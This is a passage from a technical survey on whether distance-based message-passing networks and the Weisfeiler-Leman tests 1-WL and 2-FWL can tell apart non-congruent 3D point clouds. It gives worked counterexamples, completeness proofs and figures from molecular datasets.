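Replacing one of the two points by its opposite changes a distance of 2 to $2\varphi$ and a distance of $2\varphi$ to 2. So every point, in either cloud, has two others at distance 2, two at distance $2\varphi$, and its own opposite at distance $2\sqrt{\varphi+2}\approx3.804$. All twelve points get the same colour in the first round. They then have identical inputs in every later round, so the test cannot distinguish the two clouds.

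Yet the clouds have different shapes. If we connect every two points at distance 2, the edges in A form two separate triangles, one on $u,v,w$ and another on $-u,-v,-w$, while the edges in B form a single ring, $u,v,-w,-u,-v,w$ and back to $u$. The absolute value of the triple product $(u\times v)\cdot w$ also differs. It is $2\varphi^2\approx5.24$ in A and $2\varphi\approx3.24$ in B, and no rigid motion or renumbering changes it. Both clouds are halves of a regular icosahedron, which has twelve vertices and twenty triangular faces. A consists of the vertices of two opposite faces, and the other six vertices form a copy of B.

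The example works because the points come in opposite pairs. In any cloud of the form $\pm u,\pm v,\pm w$, opposite points have the same colour because the map $x\mapsto-x$ carries the cloud to itself. The distances from $u$ to $v$ and $-v$ are $\sqrt{|u|^2+|v|^2\mp2\,u\cdot v}$. Changing the sign of $u\cdot v$ swaps these two distances, which leaves the multiset at $u$ unchanged because $v$ and $-v$ have the same colour. So the colours depend on the absolute values of the three dot products but not on their signs.

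Exchanging the names of $v$ and $-v$ flips the signs of two dot products without changing the cloud, so no single sign affects the shape. The sign of the product $(u\cdot v)(v\cdot w)(w\cdot u)$ does, and it is positive in A and negative in B. The same construction, with the three lines through opposite points meeting at 60 degrees, gives the stacked triangles and the flat hexagon that 1-WL with distances confused earlier. The two clouds could not both be flat, because Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023) proved in *Three iterations of (d-1)-WL test distinguish non isometric clouds ...* that this test never confuses two clouds that both lie in a plane.

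### Failures at any cutoff

Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti start from a structure that repeats along the $x$ axis with period $p$. Each period holds six points, $V$, $W$, $C$ and their partners $V'$, $W'$, $C'$. A partner is the original shifted by half a period, with its height $z$ reversed. Along the axis, $C$ lies midway between $W'$ and $W$, a quarter period from each. The second structure is the same except that $C$ and $C'$ have their heights reversed. This swaps the distance from $C$ to $W$ with the distance from $C$ to $W'$ and leaves all other distances unchanged. Since $W$ and $W'$ have the same colour, the multiset at $C$ doesn't change. The points $V$ and $V'$ make the structures different, because without them a half turn would carry one onto the other.

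A cutoff removes edges based only on their distance, so it removes the same entries from the multisets in both structures. The test therefore fails to distinguish the structures with any cutoff or with no cutoff.

Wrapping $P$ periods around a cylinder gives a finite cloud. A point $(x,y,z)$ moves to the angle $2\pi x/(Pp)$ and the radius $Pp/2\pi+y$, and keeps its height. Equal distances stay equal, so message passing still confuses the two clouds. With one period, each partner lands opposite its original, so the result is again a cloud of the form $\pm u,\pm v,\pm w$. With parameters that Dym and colleagues used as a test case, the distances from $C$ to $W$ and $W'$ are about 1.50 and 2.25 in one cloud and 2.25 and 1.50 in the other.

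The construction allows any number of extra pairs like $V$ and $V'$ or $W$ and $W'$, so message passing can confuse clouds of any size. It also extends to structures that repeat in two or three directions, as crystals do, so the confusion can occur even when there are infinitely many distances around each atom.

### Confused molecules

Some of these clouds are plausible molecules. With two periods, the construction yields twelve points, which can serve as the atoms of four water molecules. Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti adjusted the parameters to lower the energies, computed with a standard quantum-chemical method, and obtained three pairs that message passing confuses. The table below gives their energies in electronvolts, relative to four separate water molecules. The last column is half the gap between the two energies, which is the error on each structure if the network predicts their mean.

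| Pair | Lower energy | Higher energy | Unavoidable error on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.92 | 2.43 | 1.675 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 2.07 | 0.84 |
| 3 | −0.65 | 0.04 | 0.345 |

Over the six structures, the root mean square error is at least 1.1 eV. For comparison, the most stable arrangement of four water molecules lies 1.45 eV below four separate molecules, and the thermal energy at room temperature is about 0.025 eV. The lower structure of pair 1 is a mildly distorted version of that most stable arrangement. Small changes to the parameters gave hundreds more pairs with energies in a similar range. Message passing on distances also confuses two other pairs from Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti, one of ethene molecules about 1 eV above the most stable shape and one of carbon crystals about 2 eV per atom above diamond.

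They trained SchNet on data from 10,000 clusters of two water molecules, 5,000 of three and 2,000 of four, and compared it with a simpler model whose inputs, called SOAP features, include the angles between neighbours. Both models improved steadily on unseen clusters as the training data grew. On the confused pairs, only the SOAP model got below the error limit. Adding angles made these pairs distinguishable, but the SOAP model's error on them was still much larger than on the other clusters.

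How much this matters for water depends on which structures a model is trained on or applied to. The higher-energy structure in pair 1 lies 2.43 eV above four separate molecules, about a hundred times the thermal energy at room temperature, so a simulation at that temperature would practically never reach it. A network trained only on the lower-energy structure can fit it correctly, because the limit applies to the errors on both structures together. Pair 3 is a bigger problem because its higher-energy structure has about the same energy as four separate molecules.

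### Polyhedra and nested shells

The pairs so far all come from swapping a few distances. To find others, Li and colleagues looked for highly symmetric clouds that differ slightly, taking subsets of the vertices of regular solids. The icosahedron gives only the pair above, but the dodecahedron, which has twenty vertices, gives pairs with 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 points. In one of the 10-point pairs, all points have the same list of distances, but joining each point to its closest neighbours gives two regular pentagons in one cloud and a ring in the other, much as in the icosahedron pair.

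Other pairs of clouds combine vertices of two solids that share a centre and can have any relative size. For example, take the four cube vertices $\pm(a,a,a)$ and $\pm(a,a,-a)$, which form a rectangle. Add the points $\pm(b,0,0)$ to get the first cloud, or $\pm(0,0,b)$ to get the second. All six points lie in one plane in the second cloud but not in the first. Each cloud again consists of three opposite pairs of points. The dot product of $(a,a,-a)$ with the added point is $ab$ for $(b,0,0)$ and $-ab$ for $(0,0,b)$, and the remaining dot products agree.

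Li and colleagues also prove a theorem that turns each pair of polyhedron subsets into an infinite family of pairs. The first cloud in each new pair lies on several concentric spheres. Each sphere holds the chosen vertices, the leftover vertices or all the vertices of the solid, with the solids aligned. The second cloud is built the same way from the other subset, using the same radii and the same choices. If at least one sphere holds less than the full set of vertices, the test confuses the two clouds. With the icosahedron, this gives a pair of twelve-point clouds. One has two triangles on the inner sphere and a ring on the outer sphere, and the other has the ring inside and the triangles outside.

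The proof uses the fact that the distance between two points on spheres of known radius depends only on the angle between them. A computer check of the finitely many cases shows that points with the same colour have the same multiset of angles and colours towards each sphere. Changing the radii changes the distances in the same way for both clouds.

All of these cases depend on points within a cloud sharing a distance list. Hordan and colleagues trained a network that imitates 1-WL with distances to classify three other pairs, in which the two clouds have the same collection of distance lists but no two points within a cloud share a list. It classified these pairs perfectly, and in theory two rounds are enough to do so. On a pair from Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti's construction, it scored 50%, which is chance.

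Dym and colleagues recently ran the largest check of the examples, testing a distance-only network on 17 pairs from Li and colleagues, with 6 to 40 points, and on 4 pairs from Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti. The network separated none of the pairs with 100 random parameter settings for each. After training, it classified a pair correctly in 1 of 210 runs, and in that run the two outputs were on the order of $10^{-16}$, so rounding error decided the result.

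### Distances determine how far each point is from the centre

All the clouds above are very symmetric, and there is a theorem that explains why. It starts from a formula that Delle Rose and colleagues call the Barycenter Lemma. The barycentre, or centre, of a cloud is the average position $b$ of its $n$ points. Let $f(x)$ be the sum of the squared distances from a point $x$ to all points of the cloud. Writing $x-y$ as $(x-b)-(y-b)$ and expanding the square gives

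$$f(x)=\sum_y|x-y|^2=n\,|x-b|^2-2\,(x-b)\cdot\sum_y(y-b)+\sum_y|y-b|^2.$$

The middle term is zero because the deviations from the average add up to zero. Call the last term $S$, so that $f(x)=n|x-b|^2+S$. Adding this up over all $n$ points gives $\sum_y f(y)=nS+nS=2nS$. Substituting for $S$,

$$|x-b|^2=\frac1n\Big(f(x)-\frac1{2n}\sum_y f(y)\Big).$$

The right-hand side contains only distances between points. For the triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, the sums of squared distances are 34 at $A$, 25 at $B$ and 41 at $C$, which add up to 100, so $|A-b|^2=(34-100/6)/3\approx5.78$. Coordinates give the same value. If $B=(0,0)$, $A=(3,0)$ and $C=(0,4)$, the centre is $b=(1,4/3)$, and its squared distance from $A$ is $4+16/9\approx5.78$.

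After one round of 1-WL with distances, the colour of a point $x$ determines $f(x)$. In the second round, each point collects the colours of all the others, so its new colour also determines the sum of all the $f(y)$. From then on, points with the same colour lie on the same sphere around the centre.

The formula also works with weights. In their 2024 paper on completeness, Li and colleagues assign a mass $m(c)$ to each colour $c$ and repeat the calculation with the weighted average in place of $b$. If one colour has mass 1 and all the others 0, the result is the distance from each point to the centre of that colour class. The colours also determine the distance between the centres of any two classes.

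### Where the failures must lie

Li and colleagues prove that two distinct centres are enough to reconstruct the whole cloud, up to a rigid motion and renumbering. The failures must therefore lie among clouds in which the centres of all colour classes coincide. The paper defines two such sets of clouds, according to how the points get their colours:

- A cloud is C-symmetric if the centres coincide when the colour of a point is its distance to the centre of the cloud.
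- A cloud is D-symmetric if the centres coincide for the final colours of 1-WL with distances.

Points with the same final colour are equally far from the centre, so every D-symmetric cloud is also C-symmetric. Some C-symmetric clouds are not D-symmetric, such as an equilateral triangle with two opposite points on the sphere around it, where the line through these two points is tilted from the triangle's axis. All five points are equally far from the centre, so the cloud is C-symmetric, but further rounds split the triangle's corners into classes with different centres.

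By the theorem, distance message passing identifies every cloud that isn't D-symmetric. It distinguishes such a cloud even from D-symmetric ones, because the final colours determine whether the centres coincide.

| Cloud | Colour classes | Centres coincide? | Does the test identify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-4-5 triangle | three single points | no | yes |
| Water at rest | the oxygen; the two hydrogens | no | yes |
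| Methane at rest | the carbon; the four hydrogens | yes | yes |
| Cloud A | all six points | yes | no, it confuses A with B |

The theorem covers water, which Hordan and colleagues' two-round argument left out. D-symmetry doesn't always lead to failure. In methane, for example, all the hydrogens are equally far from each other, so there are no different distances to swap.

It follows that the failures have measure zero. For three or more points, two given points are equally far from the centre only if their coordinates satisfy a polynomial equation that most clouds violate. The solutions of such an equation have measure zero, and there are finitely many pairs of points. In all other clouds, each point has a distance to the centre that no other point shares. Each class is then a single point, so the centres differ and the cloud isn't C-symmetric. (Two points are always symmetric, but one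 distance identifies them.)

The paper's argument uses the points' distance lists instead, and it has a small gap. It relies on the assumption that points with different lists have different sums of squared distances. In the cloud $(1,0),(0,1),(2,0),(-3,-1)$, the first two points have different lists, but both sums are 20 and both points are at distance 1 from the centre. The argument from the polynomial equation does not need this assumption, so the result still holds.

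### How common are symmetric clouds in real data?

Li and colleagues counted symmetric clouds in QM9, a dataset of small molecules, and ModelNet40, a dataset of shapes of objects such as chairs and beds. Coordinates in a dataset are never exactly symmetric, so they used tolerances. They rescaled each cloud so that its farthest point was at distance 1 from the centre, rounded the distances before assigning colours, and treated centres as equal if they all fit in a small ball. They also ignored the chemical elements in QM9, which makes the clouds harder to tell apart.

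| | QM9 | ModelNet40 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clouds | about 130,000 | about 12,000, with 256 points each |
| Rounding of distances | 2 decimals | 1 decimal |
| Radius of the ball for the centres | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-1}$ |
| D-symmetric with the smallest ball | 6 | 0 |
| Symmetric with the largest ball | under about 0.15%, for either definition | no D-symmetric clouds |

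In ModelNet40, only one or two shapes were C-symmetric at any radius below 0.1. For the largest tolerance, the paper's main text gives "less than 0.1%", but its more detailed appendix gives 0.15% for QM9, or roughly 200 molecules. Confused clouds can be no more common than C-symmetric ones under the same tolerances, and some C-symmetric clouds, such as methane, are not confused.

The tolerances are smaller than the largest ball suggests. In QM9, a displacement of a few hundredths of the molecule's radius is enough to change the rounded distances. Points that would share a colour in the symmetric shape then get different colours, and their classes no longer have the same centre. In ModelNet40, each point has 255 distances to others, and a class splits if even one of them crosses a rounding boundary. It is therefore almost guaranteed that no shape there is D-symmetric, even if some are close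 to symmetric. The counts show that exact or nearly exact symmetry is rare in these datasets, but they don't measure how many clouds are moderately close to a confused pair.

### Do failures of measure zero matter?

Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti, and Hordan and colleagues, argue that confused clouds matter even if they have probability zero and hardly occur in data, because a smooth model that confuses a pair of clouds also has trouble telling apart clouds near that pair.

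The effect reaches further when the network's output changes more slowly. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of displacement. Let $X$ be at distance $r$ from one member of a confused pair and $Y$ at distance $r$ from the other. The network gives the two members the same output, so its outputs for $X$ and $Y$ differ by at most $2Lr$. If the true values at $X$ and $Y$ differ by $\Delta$, the network's error on at least one of them is at least $(\Delta-2Lr)/2$.

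In the first water pair, $\Delta$ is about 3.35 eV. Suppose two structures each lie 0.1 Å from a different member of the pair (an Å, or ångström, is roughly the length of a bond to hydrogen), and their true energies still differ by about 3.35 eV. A network with a slope of at most 5 eV per Å then has an error of at least $(3.35-1)/2\approx1.2$ eV on one of them. Getting both errors below 0.1 eV requires a slope of nearly 16 eV per Å, or about 158 eV per Å if the structures are 0.01 Å from the members.

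So the reply is correct for any network with a fixed limit on its slope, but training can make a network steeper. Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti acknowledge that a distance-based network can separate the neighbours of a confused pair by giving up smoothness, and that it then needs more data to learn. They offer this as a plausible but not conclusive explanation for why models with angles tend to do better. Their water experiment can't settle the question, since SchNet and the SOAP model differ in much more than angles, and they deliberately tuned neither. A more direct test, which they didn't run, would measure a network's error at increasing distances from a confused pair.

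For randomly placed points, the affected region is also small. The shape of a six-point cloud takes 12 numbers to describe ($18$ coordinates, less 3 for translation and 3 for rotation). A cloud of three opposite pairs takes only 6 (three lengths and three dot products). The region within distance $r$ of these clouds therefore has a volume proportional to $r^6$, so making $r$ ten times smaller makes the region a million times smaller. The volume shrinks even faster with $r$ for larger clouds. In Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti's construction, each extra pair of points adds six dimensions to the space of shapes but only two to the family of confused structures, which raises the exponent by four. But low-energy molecular structures are often symmetric, so molecular data can be far denser near confused pairs than these volumes suggest.

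A complete network can still separate point clouds poorly. Sverdlov and colleagues define the distance between two clouds as the square root of the sum of squared point displacements, after the renumbering and rigid motion that make it smallest. For distance message passing built from Lipschitz functions (those with a limited slope), they prove that no positive constant c guarantees that the outputs for two clouds differ by at least c times this distance. This holds even in the plane, where these networks can be complete.

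If three points lie on a line at $-1$, 0 and 1 and the middle one moves sideways by 0.01, its distances to the others change from 1 to $\sqrt{1.0001}\approx1.00005$, an increase of only 0.00005. The output of any Lipschitz network whose only geometric input is distances therefore changes by a similarly tiny amount, even if the network stores features for pairs of points.

There is still a case for completeness despite this. Sverdlov and colleagues also prove that if two clouds of $n$ points fit in a ball of radius 1 and are at distance $D$ from each other, their distance matrices differ by at least $D^2/(4n+2)$ in total under any matching of the rows. So the distances are nearly the same only when the clouds are nearly congruent, and nearly congruent molecules have similar energies. The networks that Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti studied cannot distinguish some structures whose energies differ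 by 3.35 eV, although the structures' distance matrices are clearly different.

Even so, a complete network can produce very small output differences for clouds that are far apart. Dym and colleagues found that one of their complete networks, with narrow layers and random parameters, separated a pair by only $7.7\times10^{-12}$. Training can increase such a difference, but when a distance-based network confuses a pair, the difference is zero for all parameters.

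## Why did 2-FWL become the standard for completeness in three dimensions?

Message passing on distances is incomplete in three dimensions because it colours single points. The 2-FWL test colours pairs of points, and Delle Rose and colleagues proved in 2023 that three rounds of it are enough to distinguish any two non-congruent point clouds in three dimensions. This result made 2-FWL the natural standard for geometric networks, because no weaker test in its family is complete in three dimensions and graph networks with the same power had existed since 2019.

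### Earlier tests and earlier networks

Checking whether two clouds are congruent was already easy for a computer. A simple algorithm first centres both clouds, $X$ and $Y$, at the origin by subtracting each cloud's average position. If $X$ is not flat, it has three points whose position vectors do not lie in one plane. For each ordered triple of points in $Y$ whose position vectors have the same lengths and pairwise dot products, exactly one rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, carries the three points of $X$ to that triple. The algorithm applies this motion to all of $X$ and compares the result with $Y$. If no triple gives a match, the clouds are not congruent. With twenty points, there are at most 6,840 triples to try, compared with $2.4\times10^{18}$ renumberings of the points.

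Hordan and colleagues cite efficient algorithms for this task from as early as 2000, and explain why these algorithms did not lead to neural networks. Training works by small adjustments, so a network has to turn each cloud into a list of numbers that changes continuously as the points move. The older algorithms' features can jump when a point moves slightly. Widdowson and Kurlin constructed continuous features that identify every cloud, but these are multisets of multisets, which don't allow training by gradient descent.

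Dym and Maron proved in 2021 that Tensor Field Networks, which pass equivariant features between points, can approximate every continuous invariant function, so they are also complete. But the proof requires features of unbounded tensor order. A feature of order $\ell$ consists of $2\ell+1$ numbers, and higher orders capture finer angular detail. Practical networks stop at a small order, where the theorem doesn't apply. Lim and colleagues obtained a similar result in 2022 for networks on tuples of points, but it requires very large tuples. Bökman, Kahl and Flinth found a universal network with small features for point clouds in the plane the same year. Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti called it an open question whether any fixed order is enough in three dimensions.

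### Rebuilding a cloud from reference points

In 2023 three groups found complete tests with small tuples. Their proofs use the fact that a point's distances to four reference points determine its position in space, provided that the four do not lie in one plane. Three reference points leave two possible positions, which are mirror images in the plane through the three. The centre of the cloud can serve as a reference point, because the barycentre formula gives every point's distance from it.

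Hordan and colleagues include the centre from the start. Their simplest complete test is 3-FWL with a richer initial colour for each triple of points, the $3\times3$ Gram matrix of dot products between the vectors from the centre to those points. This matrix determines the distances within the triple and also each point's distance from the centre.

One round of this test is enough. Choose three points whose arrows span as many dimensions as the whole cloud. Their Gram matrix fixes the arrows up to rotation and reflection. After one round, the triple's colour also contains the dot products of every other point with these three arrows, which determine that point's position relative to them. For example, if the arrows are $(1,0,0)$, $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,0,2)$, a point with dot products 3, 5 and 4 can only be $(3,2,2)$. So if two clouds have the same colours, some rigid motion maps such a triple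 in one cloud onto a triple in the other, and the same motion maps the remaining points onto each other.

This test stores $n^3$ colours, or 8,000 for twenty points. Hordan and colleagues found another complete test that stores only $n^2$, or 400. Its initial colours are the Gram matrices of pairs, and its update adds a triple product to the 2-FWL rule:

$$c_{ij}^{\text{new}}=\text{HASH}\big(c_{ij},\ \{\!\{(c_{kj},\,c_{ik},\,(x_i\times x_j)\cdot x_k) : k\}\!\}\big).$$

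The cross product $x_i\times x_j$ is perpendicular to both vectors, and its length follows from their Gram matrix. The vectors $x_i$, $x_j$ and $x_i\times x_j$ can therefore replace three points of the cloud, and again one round is enough. With $x_i=(1,0,0)$ and $x_j=(1,1,0)$, the cross product is $(0,0,1)$. The point $(3,2,2)$ has dot products 3 and 5 with the two vectors and triple product 2. Its mirror image $(3,2,-2)$ has the same dot products but triple product $-2$, so the sign determines which of the two positions is correct.

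The sign also lets this test, 2-SEWL, distinguish a molecule from its mirror image. When mirror images should count as the same, it is enough to run the test on both the point cloud and its mirror image and keep the results as an unordered pair.

Hordan and colleagues turned 2-SEWL into a network with $6n+1$ outputs that is complete for almost every choice of parameters. It appears to be the first complete network for three-dimensional point clouds whose computation grows polynomially with the number of points. After training, it classified all four of their test pairs perfectly, including the one that 1-WL with distances cannot distinguish.

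However, the triple product is computed from coordinates, so a standard graph network on the distance graph can't run this test. Ordinary 2-FWL uses only distances, so a proof that it is complete must rule out the mirror positions another way.

### The proof in the plane

Delle Rose and colleagues proved that, in every dimension $d\geq2$, three rounds of $(d-1)$-FWL on the distance graph identify every cloud. For $d=2$ the test is 1-WL with distances, and for $d=3$ it is 2-FWL. The proof gives an algorithm that computes a cloud's coordinates from its colours. If two clouds have the same colours, the algorithm returns the same coordinates for both, so they are congruent.

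The planar case contains the main idea. We place the centre of the cloud at the origin 0 and write $|y|$ for the distance from the centre to $y$. The colours of 1-WL with distances then contain the following information.

| After round | The colour of $x$ determines |
|---|---|
| 1 | the list of distances from $x$ to all points |
| 2 | the multiset $M_x$ of pairs $(d(x,y),\lvert y\rvert)$ over all points $y$ |
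| 3 | the pair $(d(x,y),M_y)$ for every point $y$ |

Take any point $u$ that is not at the centre, 0. For each other point $y$, the third-round colour of $u$ gives all three sides of the triangle with corners 0, $u$ and $y$, so the cosine rule gives the angle at 0. Let $v$ be a point for which this angle is smallest, counting only angles strictly between 0 and 180 degrees. Then no point lies strictly inside the wedge between the arrows from 0 to $u$ and $v$, since such a point would make a smaller angle with $u$. Delle Rose and colleagues call this the cone condition. If there is no such $v$, all points lie on the line through 0 and $u$, and their distances from 0 and $u$ determine their positions on it.

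We can place $u$ at distance $|u|$ from the centre in any direction, which amounts to choosing a rotation. Two positions for $v$ match its distances from 0 and $u$, and picking one amounts to choosing a reflection. The coordinates of all other points are then fixed, and the algorithm has to find them.

Each entry of $M_u$ contains a point's distances from 0 and from $u$. The circles with these radii around 0 and $u$ meet in at most two positions, which are mirror images in the line through 0 and $u$. In the same way, each entry of $M_v$ gives two positions that are mirror images in the line through 0 and $v$. If we knew which entries of $M_u$ and $M_v$ belonged to the same point, its position would follow at once, because 0, $u$ and $v$ are three reference points in a plane. The two lists don't contain this match, so the algorithm uses the empty wedge instead:

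1. Points on the line through 0 and $u$ have only one possible position in $M_u$, and points on the line through 0 and $v$ have only one in $M_v$. Place these points and delete their entries from both lists.
2. No remaining point lies in the wedge or on its edges. If one of the two positions for an entry is in the wedge, the other one is correct. Place the point there and delete its entries from both lists.
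3. Now no remaining point has a mirror image in the wedge, so the mirror images of the wedge on either side of it are also empty. Add them to the empty region, which is then three wedges wide.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the larger region until it covers the plane.

Each repetition adds one wedge on either side. If the wedge has angle $\alpha$, the region covers the plane after at most $1+\pi/\alpha$ repetitions.

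A regular pentagon takes only two passes. All five corners have the same colour and distance from the centre, so we can describe each position by its direction from the centre. We place $u$ at 0° and its neighbour $v$ at 72°. After step 1, three corners remain. In $u$'s list, one entry fits 72° or 288°, and two fit 144° or 216°. In $v$'s list, one entry fits 0° or 144°, and two fit 216° or 288°.

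| Pass | Empty region | Entries that it decides | Corners placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° to 72° | "72° or 288°" and "0° or 144°" | 288° and 144° |
| 2 | −72° to 144° | "144° or 216°" and "288° or 216°" | 216° |

### What pairs add in three dimensions

In three dimensions, a point's distances from the centre and from one other point narrow its position only to a circle, so the lists of 1-WL are no longer enough. Its distances from the centre and two other points leave two possible positions, which are mirror images in the plane through those three points. 2-FWL provides these distances because it colours pairs of points.

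The colour of a pair $(x_1,x_2)$ starts as the distance between the two points. After one round, the colour determines the distance lists of both points. These lists, together with those of the other points, give the distances $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$ from the centre. After two rounds, the colour determines the list of triples $(d(x_1,y),d(x_2,y),|y|)$ over all points $y$. The third round collects the colours of $(x_1,x_3)$ and $(x_3,x_2)$ for each third point $x_3$. The new colour therefore determines three such lists for each $x_3$, one for each plane through the centre and two of the points $x_1,x_2,x_3$.

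The rest of the proof follows the planar case, with a cone in place of the wedge. The cone has its tip at the centre and its edges along the arrows to $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. The algorithm considers all triples that do not lie in one plane with the centre and picks the one whose cone covers the smallest share of all directions. No point $w$ of the cloud can lie inside this cone, because then the cone of $w$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ would be smaller. The algorithm then places the points on the three mirror planes, rules out positions in the cone and adds the cone's mirror images to the empty region. If the cloud lies in one plane, the centre and two suitable points determine every position directly.

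For the eight corners $(\pm1,\pm1,\pm1)$ of a cube, three corners of one face, such as $x_1=(1,1,1)$, $x_2=(1,1,-1)$ and $x_3=(1,-1,1)$, give the smallest cone. For a point $(p,q,r)$, the mirror planes are $p=q$, $p=r$ and $q=-r$. Six corners lie on at least one of these planes, so each has a single position. The other two are $(-1,1,1)$ and $(1,-1,-1)$. In the list for the plane $p=q$, the entry for $(-1,1,1)$ also fits its mirror image $(1,-1,1)$. But that is $x_3$, which is on the edge of the cone, where no remaining point can be, so the corner must be at $(-1,1,1)$. In the list for the plane $q=-r$, the entry for $(1,-1,-1)$ also fits $x_1$, so the same argument determines the position of the last corner.

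In the plane, the empty region grows by a fixed angle on each side. In space, the mirror images of the cone can overlap, so it takes a separate argument to show that the region reaches every point. Once the points on the mirror planes have been removed, every remaining point is at least some distance $\varepsilon>0$ from each plane, and the lists determine a suitable $\varepsilon$. The region known to be empty therefore includes the cone and everything closer than $\varepsilon$ to a mirror plane.

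Now take any position $x$ outside this region. At least one of the mirror planes, $P$, has $x$ on one side and the cone on the other. Reflect $x$ in $P$. Let $x_m$ be the one of the three chosen points that is not on $P$. The reflection increases the sum

$$s(x)=x\cdot x_1+x\cdot x_2+x\cdot x_3$$

by $2\,\text{dist}(x,P)\,\text{dist}(x_m,P)$, which is at least some fixed positive amount. Reflections don't change $|x|$, so $s(x)$ can never exceed $|x|(|x_1|+|x_2|+|x_3|)$. After finitely many reflections, the image must therefore land in the empty region. If this takes $k$ reflections, the region contains $x$ after $k$ rounds of widening. Every point of the cloud thus gets its position after finitely many steps.

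### Can smaller tuples or fewer rounds do the same?

In three dimensions, 2-FWL is the smallest complete test in the Weisfeiler-Leman family, because 1-WL with distances is incomplete there. In the plane, 1-WL with distances is complete and is the smallest test in the family. Delle Rose and colleagues left open whether $(d-1)$-FWL is the smallest complete test in higher dimensions.

| Dimension | 1-WL with distances | 2-FWL | 3-FWL |
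|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | complete, three rounds | complete, one round | complete, one round |
| 3 | incomplete | complete, three rounds | complete, one round |
| 4 | incomplete | open | complete, three rounds |

In six dimensions, 2-FWL cannot distinguish the 4×4 rook graph from the Shrikhande graph when both are represented as point clouds. For the rook graph, the four rows of the board correspond to the corners of a regular tetrahedron with side 1 in the first three dimensions, and the four columns to the corners of another in the last three, so each square becomes a point. Two squares in the same row or column are at distance 1, and all other pairs are at distance $\sqrt2$. The Shrikhande graph also fits into six dimensions with these two distances, because its adjacency matrix has the same eigenvalues.

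The lower limit in three dimensions applies only to networks that collect distances at single points. Dym and colleagues proved in 2026 that a message-passing network with richer geometric input is complete. Networks on pairs don't need the full 2-FWL update to be complete, since Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that DimeNet, which aggregates angles and distances more weakly than 2-FWL does, is complete when all pairs of points are joined.

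Delle Rose and colleagues use a different idea to prove that one round is enough with triples instead of pairs, even if the initial colours contain only distances, not Gram matrices. The initial colours determine the sum $D$ of all pairwise distances in the cloud. Any cloud that isn't flat has three points, not on one line, whose plane has all the other points on it or on one side of it. A flat board tilted against the cloud until it can't tilt further rests on three such points.

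After one round, the colour of this triple contains every other point's distances from its three points, which leaves two mirror-image positions for each point off the plane. If two points are on the same side at heights $h$ and $h'$, moving one to its mirror position increases their squared distance by $4hh'$. The sum of all distances is therefore smallest exactly when all points off the plane are on the same side.

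We don't know in advance which triples have all points on one side of the plane, but we can tell from the sum $D$. For each triple, we build the cloud with all points on one side and add up its distances. If the total equals $D$, the cloud is correct. If the real cloud has points on both sides of the plane, the total is less than $D$. Delle Rose and colleagues describe a search through all of the exponentially many combinations of mirror positions, but checking the one-sided cloud for each triple is enough.

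Whether one or two rounds of $(d-1)$-FWL could also suffice still seems to be an open question. In the plane, two rounds are enough for clouds in which no two points have the same list of distances to the other points, so a pair that needs three rounds would have to contain such ties in both clouds.

On general graphs, the number of rounds 2-FWL needs can grow with the size of the graph. *The Classical Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm Stabilizes in O(n) Rounds* (2026) proves that the colours stop splitting after at most $5(n-1)$ rounds on a graph with $n$ nodes, and that this bound is the best possible up to a constant factor. For a graph with twenty nodes, the bound is 95 rounds, while three rounds are enough to identify any cloud of twenty points in space.

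### Networks with the power of 2-FWL

The completeness theorem meant that networks built for ordinary graphs could work on molecules without any special geometric design. All they need is a distance on each edge. Li and colleagues introduced a family of such networks in their 2023 paper on distance matrices and called them $k$-DisGNNs, short for distance graph neural networks. The best known is 2-F-DisGNN. It gives each pair of points a feature computed from their labels $z_i,z_j$ and their distance, and updates it by the 2-FWL rule:

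$$h_{ij}^{(0)}=f(z_i,z_j,d_{ij}),\qquad h_{ij}^{\text{new}}=U\big(h_{ij},\ \{\!\{(h_{iw},h_{wj}) : w\}\!\}\big).$$

For each third point $w$, the update uses $d_{ij}$, $d_{iw}$ and $d_{wj}$, the three sides of a triangle. It can therefore compute any property of the triangle, such as its angles or its area, while other networks rely on angles their designers picked by hand. For example, it can separate the two six-point clouds from the icosahedron by counting equilateral triangles with side 2.

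The paper also describes the plain $k$-DisGNN, which follows $k$-WL in collecting separate multisets, and the $k$-E-DisGNN, which adds a feature for the edge between the point that leaves the tuple and the point that replaces it. For pairs, this edge is the missing side of the triangle.

Li and colleagues proved completeness for triples and quadruples, and used a theorem by Delle Rose and colleagues for pairs. Their proofs reconstruct the point cloud from the final feature of a single tuple, which also gives universal vector outputs.

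| Network | Rounds | Complete | Proved universal for vector outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-F-DisGNN or 2-E-DisGNN | 3 | yes | no |
| 3-F-DisGNN or 3-E-DisGNN | 1 | yes | no |
| 3-F-DisGNN or 3-E-DisGNN | 2 | yes | yes |
| 4-DisGNN | 1 | yes | yes |

These theorems assume networks that simulate the test exactly, and it was unclear how big such networks must be. In the earlier proof for the matrix-multiplication network of Maron and colleagues, the suitable parameters may differ between pairs of graphs, and the features grow exponentially with the number of rounds. Hordan, Amir and Dym (2024) removed both limitations in *Weisfeiler Leman for Euclidean Equivariant Machine Learning*. They proved that, for almost every choice of parameters, a single network with $6n+1$ numbers per pair of points separates all non-congruent clouds of $n$ points. This size does not depend on the number of rounds.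 If the network only has to separate two given clouds, one number per pair of points is enough.

These layers take as much computation as matrix multiplication, which needs about $n^3$ steps in the simplest implementation and runs well on graphics processors. This made a provably complete network practical for small molecules, and 2-F-DisGNN also did well on molecular benchmarks.

### Velocities and vector outputs

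Simulations of moving particles start from velocities as well as positions. Running 2-FWL separately on each is not enough, because the same rotation and renumbering must match both. Suppose two particles are at $(1,0,0)$ and $(-1,0,0)$. In one case their velocities are $(1,0,0)$ and $(-1,0,0)$, so they fly apart. In the other, the velocities are $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,-1,0)$, so they start to circle each other. The positions are the same and a quarter turn maps one set of velocities to the other, so separate runs cannot distinguish the two cases.

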